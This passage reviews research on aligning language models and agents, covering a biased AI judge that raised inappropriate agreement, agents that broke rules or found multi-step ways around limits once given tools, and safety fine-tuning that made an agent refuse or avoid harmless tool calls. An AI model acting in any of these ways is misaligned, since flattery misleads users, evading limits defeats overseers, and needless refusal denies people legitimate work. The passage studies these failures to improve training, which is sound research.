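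Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove bias if the judge's instructions are biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each set of instructions and under a matching set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The gap was only 0.3 points after ten steps and kept growing. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The effect is modest, but removing it only requires rewriting the instructions and retraining.

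New prompts are needed when the fault appears in situations that the data leave out. Preference data consist mostly of chat, but many models now also act as agents that call tools, edit files or send messages. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without access to tools, under identical prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them once they could act, and some found multi-step ways around the limits. Although the comparison doesn't separate preference training from the rest of each model's training, it shows that good behaviour in chat is poor evidence of good behaviour with tools. Judging the same chats more accurately would not reveal the difference.

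Adding a few agentic tasks may not be enough either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learning to imitate a safe teacher with learning to imitate one that ignored safety. Both were about equally easy on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new ones. Whether an action is safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting a file may be the purpose of one request and a serious mistake in another.

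Training on a wide range of such tasks can work. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a sandbox with simulated tools, where user requests and tool outputs could each be harmless, malicious or sensitive. The training made agents more resistant to attacks while keeping them useful on harmless tasks.

The training method and the tests still matter. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that SFT on AgentAlign, a set of safety examples for agents, lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, and on a second tool test from 86% to 65%. The model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss of usefulness, but they tested on easier tasks. A developer who adds agentic prompts should therefore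 check that the model can still complete long, harmless tasks as well as refuse dangerous ones.
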